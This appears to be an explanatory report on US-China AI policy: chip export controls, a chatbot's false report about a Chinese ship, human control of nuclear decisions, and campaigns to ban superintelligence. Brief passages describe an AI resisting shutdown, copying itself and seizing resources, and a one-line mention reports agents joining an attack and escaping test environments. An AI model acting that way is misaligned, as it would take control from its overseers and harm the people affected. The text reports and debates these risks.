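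The former officials can claim only part of the credit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, months before the letter (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A coalition that included former officials had supported an earlier bill, the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the previous year's defence bill.

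Nvidia lost much of its influence in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips, and US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang eleven days later, after Trump lobbied it. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip limits to the defence bill. Without the scandal, the bills might well have failed, as the Gain AI Act did.

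### The case for selling

Jensen Huang says about half of the world's AI engineers are Chinese. His main argument is that American technology will remain the standard if they build on American hardware and software. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, argued that chip sales to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Lutnick also saw merit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*.

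Critics of the controls argue that they encourage China to develop substitutes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure that gave Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered.

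Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 Huang expected the Chinese market to be worth about $50 billion within two or three years and said that missing it would be a "tremendous loss". Companies use such revenue to fund research on the next generation of chips. Huang also denies that sales would strengthen China's armed forces, arguing that no military wants to rely on a rival's supply chain and that China has its own supercomputers.

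The White House had reasons beyond Huang's for allowing chip sales to China. The H20 was useful in trade talks, and the H200 brought the government a share of each sale. Trump also wanted friendly relations with Xi Jinping and tends to put economic concerns first. But he accepted part of the hawks' position, and has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwells. So for much of 2026 the two sides were arguing about which chips China could buy, and especially about who should decide. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Sacks endorsed a post accusing the Overwatch Act of limiting the president's authority.

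### What former officials reply

Their best reply is to the argument that chip sales would make China dependent on American technology. Pottinger called the idea that China would become addicted to American chips "pure fantasy", and quoted Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's chip industry association, who said that the purpose of importing technology is to catch up and eventually take the lead. China has put an estimated $145 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014, and set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. Finer knew of no evidence that Beijing would slow down if it could buy better American chips. If Beijing did hold back the approved H200s, as Feith suspected, that also weakens Huang's argument, because China can't become dependent on chips it refuses to take.

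The same episode is awkward for Pottinger, who had warned that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military. Four months later, none of the approved chips had arrived, apparently in part because Beijing did not want them on those terms.

On substitutes, Feith answered that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so its drive for self-reliance does not depend on them. That shows Beijing would have tried anyway, but the controls may still have affected its speed, and the jump in Huawei's shipments suggests that they may have helped the company win customers. Even so, Huawei can grow quickly and still produce a tiny fraction of what American companies do. How much the satellite precedent applies depends on chipmaking equipment. Foreign satellite makers could manage without American parts, but Huawei cannot yet replace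 the most advanced lithography machines, which is why Feith thought the rules on chipmaking equipment might matter more than those on chips.

Feith responded to the argument about revenue by saying that American companies also sell cloud services, models and applications, and that cheap access to good chips would help Chinese competitors in all of those markets. Nvidia seems able to bear the lost sales, since it has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

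Huang's claim about the military has held up worst. The June signers cited reports of restricted American chips in Chinese military systems. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. Parts of the Chinese military evidently want Nvidia's chips, even if Huang is right that it doesn't need them.

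### Smuggling and Chinese progress

Feith cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate was about 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI compute. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to measure, but court cases support the general picture. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. Huang told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

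Feith treats smuggling as proof that the controls work, since nobody smuggles what they can easily buy. Smuggling is fair evidence of demand. But if a third of China's compute arrived illegally, a lot also got past the controls, and an opponent could cite the same figure to argue that they mainly enrich middlemen. The figure supports better enforcement more clearly than it supports stricter rules.

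The quality of Chinese models is harder for the former officials to explain. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If compute decides the race and China has so little of it, its models should be falling further behind. China may be getting more compute and know-how than official sales suggest, through smuggling, rented chips and distillation. The five requests in the June letter follow from that view. Alternatively, a follower may need much less compute than a leader, in which case even perfect controls would hold Chinese models back less than Feith and Pottinger expect. Even then, the controls could matter, because compute would still limit how many people and weapons systems China could serve with those models.

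### The "badge of shame"

In September 2025 Huang said on the BG2 podcast that people wear the label "China hawk" almost as a badge of honour, and called it "a badge of shame." The Singju Post's transcript shows that he was talking about immigration and the falling number of Chinese students who want to stay in the United States, not about chip rules. He accepted that hawks want what is best for the country, but said it was unpatriotic to destroy that "pipeline of the American dream."

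At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, attacked Huang for the remark about students and connected it to Nvidia's lobbying against his chip bills. The dispute also shows that "hawk" is an imprecise word, since it can describe people who want to keep chips out of China and people who want to keep Chinese people out of America. Finer, for example, wants to keep chips out of China but rejects any general break with the country.

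### Who backs the controls, and for what reason

Support for the controls is more bipartisan than support for almost any other position on AI. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three bills and has worked with Banks on chip legislation. Scott tells anyone looking for bipartisanship, "This is it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

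The sharpest disagreement is among Republicans. The activist Laura Loomer called the Overwatch Act "pro-China sabotage", while its Republican sponsor, Brian Mast, said its critics were repeating Nvidia's talking points. Serving officials also disagreed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted tighter limits, while Lutnick leaned towards Huang. On the four tests, the controls count as mainstream on party support and nearly so on law. Serving officials make the same claim but have not always won the argument inside the administration, and opponents such as Huang address its substance.

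Some people support the controls because they fear AI itself. Leaders of two groups that campaign for AI safeguards, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the June letter, although it gives only reasons to do with China. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, criticised Huang for treating Nvidia as an ordinary hardware business. For people who fear losing control of AI, chip limits reduce the number of developers able to build a dangerous system, and a longer lead gives American companies room to slow down. Tracking chips could also help governments check whether a rival was keeping to an agreement.

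These allies would disagree about what to do with the lead. Feith told senators that strict export controls go well with light regulation at home, because American companies should be free to move fast while China is held back. At the opening of the December hearing, Warren called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for it in the next Congress.

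## Nuclear decisions and a false alert about a Chinese ship

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". More than three years earlier, the congressional commission on AI had urged the United States to seek that pledge from China. In *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, an essay published by Mint, Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, describes the 2024 affirmation as the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the dangers AI poses to national security.

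### What Biden and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May for their first talks on AI, and the presidents made their statement six months later in Lima, while attending a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The statement isn't a treaty. Neither country's legislature voted on it, it provides for no inspections, and a later president could drop it without breaking any law. It also changed little for the United States, since the Biden administration had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop.

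Like the pledge the commission proposed, the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could still let software judge whether an alarm is real and draw up the possible responses.

Much of the statement's value was diplomatic, because China had agreed to a sentence, if only one, about how it would make a nuclear decision. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) explain in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

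Sullivan proposes talks alongside competition. He expects the race for leadership in military, intelligence and commercial AI to "only intensify", and the administration he served extended export controls to AI chips in 2022. Talks and chip controls are compatible because they address different dangers. Chip controls affect who is ahead, but being ahead does not protect the United States from a false alarm in a Chinese command centre, as Danzig argued in 2018.

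Jon Finer, who was Sullivan's deputy, wanted Congress to reject concessions such as giving China chips or slowing the American programme. He evidently thinks a government can hold talks without making such concessions, though a hawk could object that Beijing will use any talks to ask for them. The commission's worry about "empty" Chinese promises matters less here than it did for autonomous weapons. If China broke the nuclear pledge, the United States would have given up nothing it wanted to do, because it does not want machines to make launch decisions.

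### How a crisis could start without a launch button

Before a commander or president orders an attack, sensors and intercepts produce data, analysts interpret it, and staff officers turn the interpretation into options. AI can introduce an error at any of these stages, and the person giving the order may have no way to see it.

The first problem is that an AI system can give a false warning. A chatbot composes its answers from probabilities learned in training, so it can state something false as fluently as something true. Engineers call this a hallucination. Even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a model checks 100,000 cargoes, ten of which contain parts for nuclear weapons. If it finds all ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others, it will flag about 110 cargoes, and roughly 100 of them will contain no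 such parts. Nuclear attacks are rarer still, and every warning of a nuclear strike on the United States so far has been false.

A false alarm does no harm if people treat it with suspicion. Someone with hours to spare can check the original intercept or photograph, but someone with ten minutes usually can't and will rely on the summary. A second opinion may not help either, because two analysts who ask the same model the same question may get the same wrong answer and take it for confirmation. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the related point in The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that operators who cannot understand or reliably override an AI system "are not truly in control."

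Overtrust in AI has already contributed to deaths. On 28 February 2026 a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed 157 people, about 123 of them children, according to UN investigators. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's internal review attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled system used in targeting. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that succeeded the commission, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that ordinary bad information may have been responsible. He compared the strike to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when planners used a faulty map. Bloomberg's account of the review is consistent with both explanations, since it lists reliance on AI as one cause among several.

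AI can also shorten the time for decisions, because armed forces adopt it partly to act faster than their rivals, and each side that speeds up leaves the other less time to think. Suppose that one country acts on a false alarm and sends up aircraft. Its opponent's systems detect the aircraft, correctly report a threat, and recommend moving forces in response. The first country sees those forces moving, which seems to confirm the original alarm. Both sides now have accurate evidence that the other is preparing to fight, even though neither has let a machine fire a weapon.

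Software that reads intelligence in seconds could give people more time to check it, and could catch errors that tired analysts miss. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, based his hopes for military AI on an analysis that attributed about half of the American-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. But those benefits depend on commanders spending the time they save on checking. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* cites officials who said that analysts in the American military in 2026 instead felt pushed to produce and share information faster.

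### The ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the American military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), and other outlets' accounts mostly repeat theirs.

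The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the military's elite units, asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had provided on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst missed the mistake and used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

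That second use of AI probably did more damage than the first. A reader might doubt an answer that visibly came from a chatbot, but in the standard format the same answer looked like the work of people who had weighed their sources.

Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, so they called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage.

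It is unclear what made them look again. If a routine check caught the error, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if one sceptical officer happened to ask where the claim came from, the next false report could get through. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

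CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior US official told CNN that the difference between the two may matter little because the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

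Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, so there is no Pentagon account to compare with the network's. The Western Journal attributes the story to the Department of War, but quotes no statement from it. The details rest on anonymous people who spoke to a single news organisation. Four sources agree on the outline, so something close to this probably happened, but the claim that it "almost started a war" is one person's judgement.

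The risk of war may be exaggerated. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* argues that boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. But the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 killed three Chinese citizens and led to a crisis between the two governments, not to fighting. However, the United States was not at war in the Gulf in 1999, and in 2026 Beijing was reportedly supplying Iran with intelligence for attacks on American troops. If a boarding party had met resistance, the situation would have been harder to calm.

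There is no public sign that the military tightened its checks afterwards. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that organisations used different tools under different rules, with no common standard for verifying the output. Meanwhile, the military continued to roll out AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 called for giving the department's three million personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". Within five months, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. On 30 September, twelve days after CNN's story, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

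### Who or what was to blame

Lynch blamed how the chatbot was used. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a chatbot is neither an autonomous weapon nor a system designed for targeting, and that leaders and staff need training in which kind of AI to use and when. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the military AI company EdgeRunner, blamed general-purpose models and recommended smaller ones trained for military tasks, which his company sells.

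Both remedies have some merit, but Minab is a reason not to rely on them. The Pentagon deliberately built Maven into its targeting process, and its own investigators still found that people had trusted the system too much. A better tool makes fewer mistakes, but that can also make its users less likely to look for the ones that remain. Labelling AI-assisted reports and having someone check the original evidence without seeing the model's answer would help more. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, similarly called for the old intelligence discipline of comparing several sources.

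In covering the episode, CNN presented people acting on false information from AI as a more immediate danger than AI going out of control, a fear that technology executives had been raising for weeks and politicians in Washington had been debating. The ship incident supports that view, since it happened to a military already using the technology at scale. The fear of losing control also had a real case behind it, as lawmakers in September 2026 were discussing the OpenAI agents that had joined an attack on another company. The two problems mostly need different remedies. Better intelligence procedures would have stopped the false report at almost no cost, but they would do nothing about agents that get out of a test environment.

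Of the former officials, Danzig gets the most support from the incident, which bears out his doubts about the human in the loop. The analyst, the commanders and the boarding teams were all humans in the loop. The officials who stopped the operation did so by checking the evidence behind the machine's answer.

Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who called for mechanisms to keep technical failures from turning into security crises. Shen said these need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in embarrassing the Pentagon, but Shen's proposal is close to Danzig's call for joint contingency planning with opponents.

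### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington a week after CNN's story. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), they set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the name does not mean the talks are about machines far more capable than people.

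CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, the two armed forces would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The military arrangement might have been more useful in the spring than the AI channel. Commanders who suspect a ship of smuggling nuclear parts are unlikely to phone its government first, since that would reveal their suspicions. But if American forces had boarded the ship and found nothing, a working line to their Chinese counterparts could have kept the mistake from escalating.

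Neither side agreed to slow down. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said it led China by a year or more. Xi was more cautious, saying that the technology must develop under human control.

Human control of military decisions came up again when the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked for details.

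As Bessent described it, this agreement is wider than Biden's because it covers all major military operations, not only nuclear ones. It is also weaker, because the 2024 statement required human control of a decision and Bessent mentioned only human involvement. The boarding of the Chinese ship would have been acceptable under the weaker standard, since people were involved throughout. No text has been published, so nobody outside the two governments can say what counts as "major".

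Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also reaffirmed in a joint declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments. The reported points of the declaration do not include AI, so Russia has apparently not joined the pledge that the commission wanted from all three powers.

Asked how the United States could cooperate with China on this while racing against it, Bessent said that the two issues were "very different". He said that America had to stay ahead, and that keeping a person involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". Bessent is a serving official of the other party, but his position is close to Sullivan's.

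The claim that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons therefore nearly passes all four tests for being mainstream. Administrations of both parties have supported the principle, and the Biden administration reached a specific agreement on it with China. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would put it into law, though Congress has not finished the bill. The test of how opponents respond hardly applies, because almost nobody in American politics argues that a machine should decide to launch.

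There is less agreement on the earlier steps, where the ship incident went wrong. The same committee declined to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the committee, introduced two bills, neither of which has passed. They are meant to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, and to protect the skills troops would need to question a machine's answer.

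## Former officials who backed calls to halt superintelligence

Sullivan and the congressional commission wanted people to stay in charge of nuclear weapons. A smaller group of former security officials has gone much further, asking that nobody build superintelligence until people know how to control it. In 2025 and 2026 they backed a book, a public statement and a campaign in the British Parliament. Some expect human extinction if governments do nothing, while others only think the warning should be heard.

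### The book and its four endorsers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They reason that because models learn their behaviour in training, nobody chooses or can fully inspect the goals a model ends up with. In their view, a system far more capable than people would pursue those goals, and would have reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off. Humans would lose the resulting conflict and have no second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop such development, enforced as a last resort by strikes on data centres.

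MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* includes comments from four people who once held security posts in the US government. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised Barack Obama on nuclear security, makes the strongest statement. He calls the book "a compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity, and wants governments to act together. He has worked on arms control for years, so he is familiar with international agreements as a remedy.

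R.P. Eddy, a counterterrorism specialist who was a director on Bill Clinton's National Security Council, wrote "I wish this wasn't real" and told readers to demand guardrails. But he also says he will "keep betting on humanity", which suggests that he does not think extinction is the likely outcome.

Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts the book's thesis that AI's current path leads to extinction, though he admits that his doubt "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". He still supports precautions against the worst case because AI is changing so fast. This reasoning can justify precautions even if the worst case is unlikely, provided they are affordable, but the book's precautions would close down the main project of several of the world's largest companies. Shanahan says only that they "deserve serious consideration", which doesn't commit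 him to any of them.

Suzanne Spaulding, who ran the Department of Homeland Security body that is now the government's main cybersecurity agency, asks the least of readers. She calls the issue "incredibly serious" but says they need not agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions to find it worth their time. She does not say whether she agrees with them herself, so only one of the four clearly accepts the book's thesis.

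Publishers print only praise, and MIRI chose whom to approach mainly by whose endorsement would help. The four comments are therefore weak evidence of what former officials think in general, and even weaker evidence that the book is right. They are better evidence of what a former official can say without losing respect. One MIRI employee had expected both Shanahan and Spaulding to disagree strongly and refuse. People in Washington told MIRI they were surprised that Shanahan had commented at all.

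### Private praise and public silence

In the months before publication, MIRI also discussed the book with members of Congress, executive branch officials and their staff. According to MIRI, many declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

They may have agreed and feared looking foolish or contradicting a White House that wanted fewer limits on AI. But people also tend to be polite about a book when someone connected with its authors hands them a copy, and some readers found the argument interesting without being convinced. MIRI had a book to promote and gave no names or numbers, so outsiders can't tell how far the people who complimented the book agreed with it.

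Still, all four security endorsers had already left government. Similarly, Jonathan Berry, a former British AI minister, now wants binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, along with tests and off switches, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The government he served in preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Leaving office may have freed Berry to speak, but AI also became much more capable in the meantime, which is a good reason to change his mind.

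### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released a 30-word statement with much the same remedy as the book. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it "safely and controllably".

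*Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) lists the best-known security figures who signed the call to halt superintelligence. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the American military, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed.

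Wolfsthal signed too, as did Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes both but not Mullen or Rice. Wolfsthal rejected the idea of a struggle between optimists and "so called doomers", a dismissive word for people who warn of catastrophe. He wrote that nobody should release such a technology until its developers know it cannot escape human control. Beall thought it prudent to listen when researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers.

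The signers interpreted the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had argued with Robert Work over autonomous weapons, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute has called it a ban. The statement allows either reading because it names no body to judge whether scientists agree and no measure of public support. If researchers keep disagreeing about safety, a temporary prohibition could last indefinitely.

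Signing a statement also does not commit anyone to act on it. In March 2023 the same institute organised a letter asking companies to pause work on more powerful models for six months, but no major developer did. O'Brien notes that the letter's most prominent signer, Elon Musk, was quietly founding an AI company at the time.

The statement had more than 700 signatures at its release, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*, and over 15,000 by that evening. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* put the total at 32,214 soon afterwards, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put it at almost 65,000 by the end of the month. Most of the new signatures came from members of the public, so the growth shows how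 widely the statement spread but is weak evidence of opinion among security professionals.

### What the poll asked

The institute released a poll with the statement, and press reports repeated three of its figures: only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, 64% wanted no superintelligence until it was safe, and 73% wanted robust regulation. The institute paid for the poll, which the research firm Bryson Gillette conducted. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

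The 64% combines the 30% of respondents who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the roughly 34% who said that developers should wait until they had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Another 16% favoured going ahead, including 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" and others who preferred normal business processes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). When the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, he was counting the undecided and those content with ordinary commercial development as opponents of a race.

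The 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, which is different from a prohibition. Respondents could back several approaches, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. The other 64% figure comes from a different question.

Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. Its summary of the debate was balanced enough, with supporters promising "enormous benefits" and critics warning of "extreme risks". But respondents also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, a disputed forecast that probably made some of them more cautious.

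Even so, the main finding looks fairly robust. Among the people who knew most about what AI can do, 72% wanted to wait or never build superintelligence, compared with 49% of those who knew least. But most respondents also saw reasons to build it, and 59% thought that competing with other countries was a good one. The poll suggests that the statement's second condition, public buy-in, was far from being met.

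### Des Browne and the British campaign

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office since November 2024. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed its statement. City AM named the former defence secretary Des Browne as one of the campaign's leaders. The campaign described superintelligence as potentially "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons".

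In the text they signed, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, supporters agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI, but they do not ask for a ban. The list includes Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat and nationalist politicians, some of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

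Browne went further in 2026, as he was retiring from the House of Lords. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an essay for the defence think tank RUSI, he wrote that as defence secretary he had thought nuclear war the greatest danger facing humanity. He now considers superintelligence "analogous in scale". He mainly argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, while a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, so a government that built one would be giving up control of it.

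He also recalls that scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, calculated whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead because they found the risk extremely small. He writes that leading AI scientists today see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than people. He is right that nobody has made a comparable calculation for AI. But some prominent researchers doubt that superintelligence is near, so the scientists he cites don't represent the whole field.

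Browne has relevant experience. NTI's *Statement by the EASLG* records that he was vice chair of that nuclear-risk group from 2014 until 2026. But he isn't a detached observer, since RUSI's *Lord Des Browne*, a short biography, lists him as an adviser to ControlAI. The book, the October statement and the British campaign also have overlapping supporters, so they do not represent three independent groups of security experts reaching the same conclusion. Browne signed the statement, and Wolfsthal both signed it and endorsed the book. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backs ControlAI and helped to found the Future of Life Institute.

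By July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who was leading it, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. This is unusually literal securitisation, because Berger wants the state to declare the threat. The campaign names no enemy state and wants an agreement with rivals, so it is not hawkish. Berger also wants serious investment in British AI, so her motives include a fear of falling behind.

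On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek a global treaty. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Campaigners had gathered more names for binding regulation than for a ban, but the comparison is rough because they had much longer to collect names for regulation. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

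### Could anyone verify a ban?

Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the House of Lords, told a debate there in January 2026 that a moratorium would be unenforceable (Hansard, 2026). A ban would be hard to enforce because people can copy software in seconds and laboratories can keep discoveries secret. Tarassenko instead asked the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI, including the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to open their models to safety testing, which is voluntary in Britain.

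Philip Hunt, the Labour peer who called the debate, had already responded to such doubts. He said that governments agreed on a major nuclear treaty in the 1980s and, in the 1990s, on a convention against chemical weapons that 98% of countries have ratified. Under those treaties, inspectors could look for physical things such as missiles and factories. The nearest equivalents for AI are the chips and data centres that companies need for training. The chip tracking that China hawks want would help inspectors find them.

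The American and British bills both depend on this idea. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes an American bill that covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that officials would revise every year. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the British bill defines superintelligence by what it could do, and covers any AI able to seriously damage national security by disabling or getting around human authorities. Nobody can safely test for that ability once a system has been built, so the bill also restricts the "precursors" of such a system.

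Counting chips would probably catch a large project today. It would become less reliable as developers learned to do more with less computing power, and officials might then have to restrict much smaller projects. Paul Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, admitted in the January debate that a ban would be hard to agree on and even harder to enforce, but he saw no alternative. His position is consistent if he thinks extinction is likely, but it will not persuade people who think extinction is very unlikely.

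### Would China stop?

Critics of the American bills warn that slowing down would make the country less competitive. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, answers in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence would threaten every country no matter who built it. He wants a national ban, agreements between governments, and an allied policy to "prevent and deter" anyone else from building it. Browne similarly argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control.

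Browne's argument depends on whether Beijing believes superintelligence is uncontrollable. If Chinese leaders thought their engineers could control it, they would have the same reason to race as an American who trusts American engineers. Deterring them could then require the kind of threats the book accepts, and a policy of restraint might lead to confrontation. When Xi Jinping and Trump met in September 2026, they agreed to talks on AI but not to slow its development.

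Pauline Neville-Jones, a former British security minister, has fears close to Browne's but expects less from diplomacy. She told the Lords that a moratorium was "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others who tried. She preferred steps that Britain could take alone, such as making companies report what they were developing and submit to audits.

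### Do the signers know enough?

Mullen, Rice and Browne are not AI researchers, so their support is not evidence about whether engineers could control a superintelligence. Browne replies that political leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists building a technology say it threatens humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI, also supported the October statement.

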